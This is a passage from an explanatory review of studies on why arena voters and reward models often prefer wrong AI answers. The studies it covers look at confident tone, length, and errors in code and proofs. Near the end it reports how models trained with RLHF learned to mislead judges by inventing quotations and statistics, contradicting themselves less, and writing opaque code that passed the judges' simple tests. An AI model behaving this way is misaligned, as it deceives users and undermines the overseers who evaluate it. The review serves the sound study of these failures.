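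| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation rejected its verdict only 35% of the time. This was worse than random guessing, and people with no help did better on the same claims.

Even 35% slightly overstates how many errors people recognized, because some people reject a verdict for no good reason. The same group rejected 13% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. If they would also have rejected 13% of the wrong ones by accident, they recognized about a quarter of the errors: (35 − 13) / (100 − 13) = 25%. Each group had only 16 people, so the 35% has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points.

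Many workers said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and simply trusted ChatGPT. Workers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them read more carefully.

People who caught ChatGPT's mistakes most often noticed that its explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can see the contradiction without knowing anything about American judges. This method fails when a wrong answer is internally consistent, and better models presumably contradict themselves less.

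The last row of the table is the closest to an arena battle, because people saw one explanation supporting the claim and another opposing it. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, so people sided with the wrong explanation about 31% of the time. Seeing both explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that verdict was right.

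An arena's wrong-answer win rate on equally hard claims would probably be higher than 31%. ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point instead of arguing its assigned side, and people then chose the answer that both explanations supported. This accounted for 27% of the reasons people gave in this group. Wrong answers in an arena rarely include such a concession. They are more likely to resemble ChatGPT's defense of a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, which stated that he ranked third in all-time wins. Some people believed this invented figure even though the opposing explanation correctly ranked him fifth.

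### Confidence as a separate cause

In most of these comparisons, a wrong answer could win for several reasons at once, including its tone and its length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to some of the prompts. One version of the instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain.

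Crowdworkers then marked each output for several types of error, with instructions to check the facts using Google or Wikipedia. The three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs. The table compares how often each group found a factual error, excluding cases where the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd found an error | Researchers found an error | Most the crowd can have caught |
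|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowd's rate by the researchers' rate. The result is an upper limit on the detection rate, calculated as if every error the crowd marked was real and the researchers' sample was typical. The true rate is probably lower, because crowdworkers marked some errors that were not there. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers answers to a different question from the one in the prompt. Workers marked these as less factual, even though being off-topic does not make a statement false, which suggests that people find more faults in answers they dislike.

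On the other hand, the researchers used the most common of several workers' judgments on each output, so an error that only one worker noticed usually would not count. A single reader, like an arena visitor, might therefore notice more errors than these ceilings suggest.

The researchers' own figures are also rough. They covered five hidden-instruction settings, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each percentage is based on about 60 outputs. That makes 24.6% about 15 outputs and 12.5% no more than eight. Assertive outputs may not have contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the crowd marked only half as many errors in them, and a drop in the true error rate would have to be large to explain that. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of their result.

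Outputs rated as more assertive were also rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. If tone does affect both judgments, it lowers d and raises q, so a confident wrong answer benefits from both effects.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test of wording in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across six experiments, 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

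In three of the experiments, the researchers had the model begin by writing that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answer. Participants' confidence rose at each step, for all three models and both kinds of question. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so the wording must have caused the change.

People had little besides the model's answer to base their own on. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answers were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected.

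### Whether a hedge marks the right answers

If people trust confident answers, a model could warn them by hedging when it is likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle rather than factual statements. In recorded sessions, a person who could not see the AI model's board had told it which puzzle piece to place. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK and asked whether they would accept each move. The model had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

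When people saw the model's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57%, because people could compare the description with the instruction.

The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell to 34%, compared with 59% for the same moves with a description but no hedge. Acceptance of right moves hardly changed, going from 79% to 74%.

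Only someone who already knows the answers can place hedges this accurately. In another version, the hedges followed the model's reported uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. People believed the misplaced hedges too, and acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%.

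In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model had assigned the higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time. When the researchers selected the cases in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

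Their own multiple-choice answers did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the correct one. An arena voter is in a better position because a second answer is already on the screen.

Models are less helpful without special instructions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with key information missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The figure ranged from 61% to 83% across the models. Only about 2% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". Most were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "generally".

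The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). To see how much this would help a voter, suppose a right and a wrong answer appear side by side, and each is hedged at its own rate, independently of the other.

| Which answer has a hedge | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong one | 22% |
| Only the right one | 8% |
| Both or neither | 70% |

A voter who always picks the unhedged answer, and tosses a coin when both answers hedge or neither does, would choose the wrong answer about 43% of the time. Confidence is therefore a helpful guide, as the confidence heuristic predicts, but only slightly better than a coin toss. Relying on it would probably mislead voters if one model hedged carefully and its opponent never did.

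These rates may not hold for an arena's top-ranked models. Sadi and colleagues used open-weight models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and half of the questions were deliberately incomplete. Models might hedge differently with more reasoning or with clear questions.

### Length as a separate cause

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

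People trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation, and more still when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them spot mistakes. Given a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to matter. If people voted according to this confidence, wrong answers would win about 45% of the time, with or without the long explanations. This estimate is rough, because the right and wrong answers were to different questions.

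Unlike a vote log, this design separates length from quality, because the answer was equally right or wrong in every version.

The extra trust may cancel out if both answers in a battle are long, but it becomes a problem when the wrong answer is longer. Based on Wu and Aji's ratings, a 100-word answer with major errors would be expected to win 41% of the crowd's votes against a correct answer of the same length, but 58% against a correct answer of 50 words. If workers noticed the errors in 20% of comparisons in both cases, those who missed them must have picked the longer answer about 71% of the time.

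Length affected the experts as well. The answer with major errors went from 17% of their votes to 31% when the correct answer was half as long. If experts noticed the errors 73% of the time and still voted for that answer in only 5% of those cases, they would have had to choose it every time they missed the errors to reach 31%. It seems more likely that some experts saw the errors and still preferred the more detailed answer. The value of e would then be well above 0.05 when the correct answer is short, although chance could also explain part of the result.

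Preferring more detail can be reasonable, since a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. But adding three major errors to the extra 50 words does not make the longer answer more useful.

### How an arena differs from these experiments

Steyvers et al., Si et al. and Hosking et al. asked people directly about correctness, so their detection rates are probably higher than an arena's would be. Sharma et al. and Wu and Aji's main experiment asked people to choose the better answer, so this problem affects them less.

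Paid workers may catch more or fewer errors than visitors who vote on AI answers. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of outputs, and their workers typically earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. A visitor who needs the answer might take longer, but a casual visitor may do worse than these workers, whom the researchers screened and tested for attention.

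Wrong answers should win more often when voters are banned from searching than they would in an arena, where visitors can look things up. The effect is probably small. Hosking and colleagues told workers to search, but the workers still found far fewer errors than the researchers did. Voters in Search Arena also seemed not to open the links they were shown.

The wrong answers in these experiments also differ from those in an arena. Sharma and colleagues selected theirs from thousands of attempts to deceive, and Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to fool others, so both sets of errors should be harder to catch than usual. Wu and Aji's major errors were easier to catch than most mistakes today's models make, so the crowd's 41% might be too low for current answers with equally serious but less ridiculous errors. Most of the experiments also used models from 2023 or 2024, whose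 errors were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

The hardest difference to assess is that arena visitors write their own questions. Visitors who know their subject will catch errors that a random worker would miss, which would reduce how often wrong answers win. Visitors who believe a myth may favor the answer that repeats it, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, which would have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues likewise expected their workers to be more reliable than the person who holds the misconception. Researchers could measure which effect is larger by letting people ask their own questions, recording what they already believe, and checking both answers after the vote.

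## Experiments with programming and mathematics answers

Answers about programming and mathematics are often definitely right or wrong, but people have to run the code or follow the argument to find out which. Experts should therefore catch more errors than novices, and people who test an answer should catch more than people who only read it.

### ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They put each one to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The sample balanced popular questions with obscure ones and old with new. Two of the researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials.

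Incorrect information appeared in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. One false statement was enough for an answer to count as incorrect, so some of these answers may still have solved the problem. ChatGPT did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect) than on older ones (47%). It also did worse on the least viewed questions (58%) than on the most viewed (45%).

The most common errors were conceptual (54%), where ChatGPT misunderstood the question. Factual errors (36%), faulty code (28%) and misused terms (12%) followed, and some answers had more than one type. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports when someone tries to run the program. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and misused or invented functions for 39%. Faulty logic often produces no error message. For example, ChatGPT might write a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above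 10. The program would run without an error but skip the loop every time.

### What twelve programmers noticed

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge some of these answers. The researchers randomly chose eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants rated a ChatGPT answer and a human answer, both in the same format, and picked the one they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes, and together they judged 56 pairs, or about four minutes a pair.

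| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answers that participants recognized as incorrect | 60.66% |
| Incorrect answers they missed | 39.34% |
| Times they preferred ChatGPT's answer | 34.82% |
| Incorrect answers among the ChatGPT answers they preferred | 77.27% |

When a wrong ChatGPT answer was paired with a correct human one, the wrong answer won an estimated 43% to 49% of the time, not the 77% that the last row might suggest. The 77% is higher because most of the ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong. If participants saw wrong and right ChatGPT answers in the same five-to-three ratio as the questions, about 35 of the 56 pairs contained a wrong one, and these won 15 to 17 times. The number of wins is uncertain because the published percentages do not fit a single count. 34.82% of 56 is 19.5 preferences, while 77.27% matches 17 out of 22. The estimate also assumes that the human answers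 were correct.

By the same calculation, ChatGPT's correct answers won only 21% to 24% of their pairs. That group had only three questions, and the human answers to them may have been very good, so the result does not show that programmers prefer errors. A study of twelve people and eight questions is also too small to give a precise rate for programmers in general.

The figures suggest that some participants noticed an error and still preferred the answer. In the vote model, if people notice 61% of errors (d = 0.61) and e is 0.05, wrong answers would get only 42% of the votes even if q were 1. If q was 0.7, participants must have chosen the wrong answer at least a quarter of the times they noticed the error.

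In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Four preferred ChatGPT's answers for their polite, structured style, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers.

Every participant tested code from at least one answer, but they tended to miss errors that took a long time to check, such as those that required using a full programming environment or reading a lot of documentation.

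### Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. They said the answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good", as quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT for Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers were also very easy to produce, and many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them. The moderators called such answers "substantially harmful" to the site and its users, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

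Users of the site vote answers up or down, which pushes bad answers out of sight only if enough people check each one. ChatGPT let anyone post plausible answers faster than volunteers could test them.

The company later looked for ways to use AI without relying on unchecked answers. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment on sister sites, during the ban, that hid AI answers until the community had verified and edited them. In December 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) launched AI Assist on its main site. The tool searches for existing human answers and shows them with credit to their sources. A language model then reviews them and adds its own knowledge if necessary, so the result can still contain claims that no person has checked.

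Programmers have largely stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 109,120 new questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The site's ban on generative AI is unlikely to be the cause. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied such bans across the site's whole network and found effects only in communities outside science and technology, where bans increased the number of questions. According to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% of surveyed developers said they visited less often for simple questions, and some said they came to verify AI answers.

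### Reading code without testing it

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), programmers read assertions written by an AI model and judged whether they were correct. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true at that point, such as that a list is not empty. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, but were about equally confident in both cases.

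They also rejected 26% of the correct assertions. If we allow for lucky rejections, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues, they recognized only about 31% of the errors: (49 − 26) / (100 − 26).

Explanations did not reliably help the programmers, and low-quality ones cut their odds of a correct judgment by 42% while making them more confident. This matters for arenas because code there usually comes with an explanation from the model that wrote it. But in BigCodeArena, which runs the programs, voters did about as well as experts.

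People can also like an explanation that does not help them. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) had a language model rewrite Python error messages. Participants found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster. The rewritten messages would probably have won a vote easily.

### Beginners and experts

Beginners often cannot tell what AI-written code does, let alone whether it is correct. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) tested this on 160 tasks, half of them with buggy code. Students understood the problem description in 59% of tasks but the code in only 33%, and they did significantly worse when the code had a bug. They may have read the code for what it was supposed to do and overlooked what it actually did, which is how a voter would miss a bug.

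Fixing a bug seems much easier once someone has pointed out that it exists. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory course in 2025. The students described a task, and GPT-4o mini wrote the program. If the program was correct, the system usually inserted a small bug. One bug changed where a sorting program's inner loop started. In the usual form of that algorithm, this change makes the program sort numbers in descending instead of ascending order.

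The system ran tests and showed the students which ones had failed, so the experiment does not measure whether they would have noticed the bugs themselves, as an arena visitor who only reads the code would have to. After seeing a failed test, the students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt if the error was an inserted bug than if it came from their own unclear instructions.

Learners are worst at catching a chatbot's errors when it is teaching them something new. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting errors and a small bonus for using it. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative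 Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but most evidently did not notice. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none. Many checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed, which does not work for anyone new to the subject. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

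| Who judged | What they judged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 programmers who could run the code (Kabir and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 answers from 2023 | 61% |
| Programmers (Kaufman) | AI-written assertions | 49%, or about 31% after allowing for lucky rejections |
| 177 statistics learners (Li, Song and colleagues) | Errors programmed into a chatbot | About 15% reported |

The order in the table fits the idea that knowledge and testing help, but the tasks differed too much to prove it. Comparisons within a single study are less clear. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) gave programmers GPT-4o mini as a debugging aid and used software that can prove whether a fix is correct. Experts could often tell when the model was making things up, while novices were at serious risk of following it. But the sample was small, and the model did help complete novices with simple bugs.

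Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between people's familiarity with a topic and whether they missed an error, but their study was too small to detect even a large difference. If people missed 30% of errors on familiar topics and 50% on unfamiliar ones, with about 17 judgments for each, the 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 16 points and would usually not be statistically significant.

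Students' accounts also suggest that expertise helps people catch AI errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly reported catching errors in coding and other technical topics. These reports are inconclusive, however, because students cannot report the errors they missed.

### Incorrect proofs that people found helpful

In mathematics, a reader may spot an error and still find the answer helpful. For *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), Collins, Jiang and colleagues asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to work on undergraduate-level proofs with three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4). Participants did not know which model they were using. They rated each response from 0 to 6, separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers published 261 of these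 interactions.

Correctness and helpfulness ratings generally rose together, but not always. One participant rated a GPT-4 response 2 for correctness ("Multiple critical maths errors") and 4 for helpfulness ("Somewhat useful"). The response outlined a correct proof and mentioned the rank–nullity theorem, a standard linear algebra result that the proof needed. Someone who knew the subject could have built a sound proof from these parts.

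Other responses got 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, some because they were too wordy. If these two kinds of response had been paired in a battle, a visitor who voted for the more helpful one would have knowingly chosen the proof with critical errors, and the vote would have followed Arena's instructions.

Whether a flawed proof is helpful depends on what the person wanted. Some participants began by pasting in the whole problem, but others asked for a definition, a general fact or a single step. A professor who needs to be reminded of a theorem can ignore the errors around it, but those errors matter to a student who copies the proof into an assignment.

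Participants judged correctness themselves, so a wrong answer would get a high correctness score if they missed the error. The study can therefore show that people sometimes value an answer they know is wrong, but not how often they mistake a wrong proof for a right one. Votes on mathematics in Arena's logs have the same problem, since an answer's plausibility predicted them about as well as its correctness did.

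### Wrong results, gaps and rare bugs

Some errors are much easier to see in a side-by-side comparison than others.

| Type of error | What the voter sees | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | Two different results | Working out or substituting the result |
| Gap in a proof | Two arguments for the same conclusion | Following every step |
| Bug in a rare case | Two programs that work on ordinary inputs | Trying the unusual input |

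When two answers give different numbers, the voter knows that at least one is wrong. Two proofs usually end with the same conclusion, the one stated in the prompt, so comparing their conclusions doesn't reveal a gap in either. Testing can also miss rare bugs. If a bug affects one input in 100, ten random tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 100 tests have about a 63% chance.

Expert graders also agree less often on whether the reasoning is faulty than on whether the result is wrong. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests AI models on research-level proofs, and several people independently graded 18 of its questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement was probably about how to classify an error that both graders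 had seen. Even so, experts may also miss some of the faulty steps that arena voters miss.

Faulty reasoning seems harder to find in longer answers. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to the statistics experiment, learners caught more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less. They did not consult other sources more often, so they probably followed the shorter reasoning more closely.

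### Fewer errors that are harder to find

The mistakes that current models still make may be harder to notice than those in most of these experiments, because obvious mistakes are the easiest for developers and the models themselves to remove.

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before checking the steps. People with poor mathematical intuition tend to make superficial mistakes that raise a reader's suspicion, but AI-written proofs often lack these mistakes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes their spelling, grammar and formatting as nearly flawless. It also notes that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Experts have not yet checked a substantial number of these, and some submitters say they are not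 qualified to judge them.

Even professional reviewers can miss the remaining errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro revised the proof to fix it. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

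The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision despite these mistakes. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined the principal results in a collection called *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, found no confirmed substantive error that remained, though it did not rule out gaps. So the results can be right even when the written arguments contain mistakes that specialists miss and that an arena visitor would have very little chance of finding.

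People also have less reason to look for errors as errors become rarer. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, one of which contains an error. A mathematician could spend every day confirming correct work and still miss the flawed paper. A reader who caught half of the errors would have to check an average of 200 papers to find each one.

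Programmers may already be checking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in public AI research projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on changes made with AI, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI use, as they had on all changes in early 2024. This is only suggestive, because better code would also attract fewer comments.

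The clearest measurement of how an error's size affects detection comes from education. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the changes when a rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. If better models make smaller mistakes in code and proofs, people will probably catch a smaller share of them.

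As an invented example of how this would affect arena votes, suppose voters notice 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. Older models make obvious errors in 20% of answers and subtle errors in 10%, while newer models make obvious errors in 2% and subtle errors in 6%. In each battle, two equally good models answer independently, with e = 0.05 and q = 0.6.

| | Older models | Newer models |
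|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 8% |
| Errors that voters notice | 60% | 35% |
| Battles with exactly one right answer | 42% | 15% |
| Wrong-answer win rate | 27% | 41% |
| Share of all battles in which a wrong answer beats a right one | 11% | 6% |

Visitors are better off with the newer models, since they choose a wrong answer over a right one about half as often. But in battles where only one answer is right, their votes become a less reliable guide to which one it is. Each of those votes would then give a leaderboard or a reward model less information about accuracy, and there would be fewer of them.

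Better models do not always make subtler errors. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 answered six correctly, and its errors on the other 15 were of the same types as GPT-3.5's.

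## What models learn when trained on such votes

If a developer trains a model on votes for wrong answers, the model learns to write more answers of that kind, and people who have never visited an arena then receive them.

### From a missed error to a habit

Take the vote on the cake pans, which the wrong answer won. When a reward model trains on that preference label, it tries to reduce

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{won}}) - r(x, y_{\text{lost}})\big)$$

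where r is the reward model's score and σ is the same function as in style control. If both answers have the same score, this quantity is 0.69. Raising the winner's score by one point reduces it to 0.31.

One mistaken label among thousands has almost no effect. But a reward model uses the same parameters to score answers to every prompt, so it mostly learns features that winning answers share across many prompts, such as a confident tone. The volume of a 9-inch pan matters for too few questions to be such a feature. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model's output as the probability that an answer is the preferred one in a pair, which is different from the probability that it is correct.

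In an invented example, 1,000 battles each pair a confident answer with a hedged one, and exactly one of the two is correct. The confident answer is correct in 600 battles, and voters choose it in 90% of them. It is wrong in the other 400, but voters often miss the errors and choose it half the time. The confident answer therefore wins 540 + 200 = 740 votes. A reward model that detects tone but can't check facts will score confident answers about 1.05 points higher, which is ln(740/260). If voters had always chosen the correct answer, the difference would be 0.41.

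Training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a model that sounded confident in 50% of its answers before training will sound confident in 74% afterwards with β = 1, and in 96% with β = 3. The model can change its tone without learning any facts, so its answers may not become more accurate.

### How often reward models prefer the wrong answer

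Real reward models can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions whose answers can be checked automatically, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had a language model answer each question 32 times, then paired its correct answers with its incorrect ones. The table shows how often three of the reward models preferred the incorrect answer. The last row is for a baseline that always prefers the longer answer.

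| Reward model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 23% | 21% | 41% | 32% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 30% | 35% | 43% | 51% |
| Longer answer | 52% | 50% | 52% | 69% |

These figures are the reward models' equivalent of a wrong-answer win rate. The reward models did fairly well on mathematics and general knowledge, but not much better than chance on graduate-level science. Two of the three were also close to chance on programming, probably because they could read the code but not run it. The three models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of arena votes.

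Among answers from the same model, length did not predict correctness in three of the subjects, and in programming the longer program was usually the wrong one. Length could still be a sign of correctness when the longer answers come from a better model.

Frick and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers. A good reward model should find a correct answer more often when it has more to choose from, but on programming questions, many got worse beyond a certain number of answers. A larger set is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. RLHF searches for high-scoring answers much more widely than this, so it can have the same problem.

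### A taste for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score out of ten to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when the answer was poor.

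The numbers were random, so they were unrelated to quality. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores of this kind, which suggests that the reward models had generalized from something similar, such as an assured tone. The experiment does not show whether that preference came from human voters, but that explanation would fit the earlier experiments, in which people found fewer errors in assertive text and believed answers that began with "I am sure".

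Leng and colleagues found that language models trained with RLHF gave themselves mostly high confidence scores, while the same models before RLHF used more of the scale. They then ran RLHF themselves on two small models and tested them on six sets of questions. Accuracy generally improved, but calibration got worse, meaning that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. People who use stated confidence to choose between answers would therefore have a less reliable cue.

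The problem can be at least partly fixed. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to score the better answer in each pair higher when it was stated with high confidence, and the worse answer higher when it was stated with low confidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

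Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of what models learn from such votes, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the answers and could see the passage as they did so. They had three minutes for each answer, but an average passage of about 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python judged whether a program solved a problem. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct judgments.

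For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on 38,716 preference labels from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. No large set of human judgments existed for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

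| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward model trained on arena votes, the judges' error detection rate fell from 53% to 30%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Even the 30% figure overstates how many errors the judges caught, because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

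The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each case. Each percentage therefore has a standard error of roughly 5 points, and the increases in the reading task are much too large to be due to chance. The programming result depends on only ten judges. Nine of them made more mistakes after the training, but the overall increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

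The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on imperfect rewards. So reinforcement learning does not inevitably make errors more persuasive, and the main cause in the other models seems to have been their flawed rewards.

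### What the trained models did differently

In the reading task, models invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence became more believable after training. On a question about open-access journals, the original model defended a wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' income. The trained model presented made-up quotations with economic estimates in billions of dollars, and the judge cited these statistics as a reason to agree.

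After RLHF, the model also contradicted itself less, so judges had fewer signs of the mistakes it still made. Before training, it might defend one option and then drift into arguing for the other, which judges noticed easily. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often caught ChatGPT's mistakes by noticing contradictions.

The programs changed in a similar way. Judges tended to look for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, a judge's few simple tests made the worse program look better. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program failed the first one but passed 58.3% of the full set.

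Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of result, because the models could gain more by influencing what judges noticed than by answering correctly. But Wen and colleagues made it unusually hard for the models to answer correctly.

### A replication that reversed the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the original code. They found that the training process cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage.

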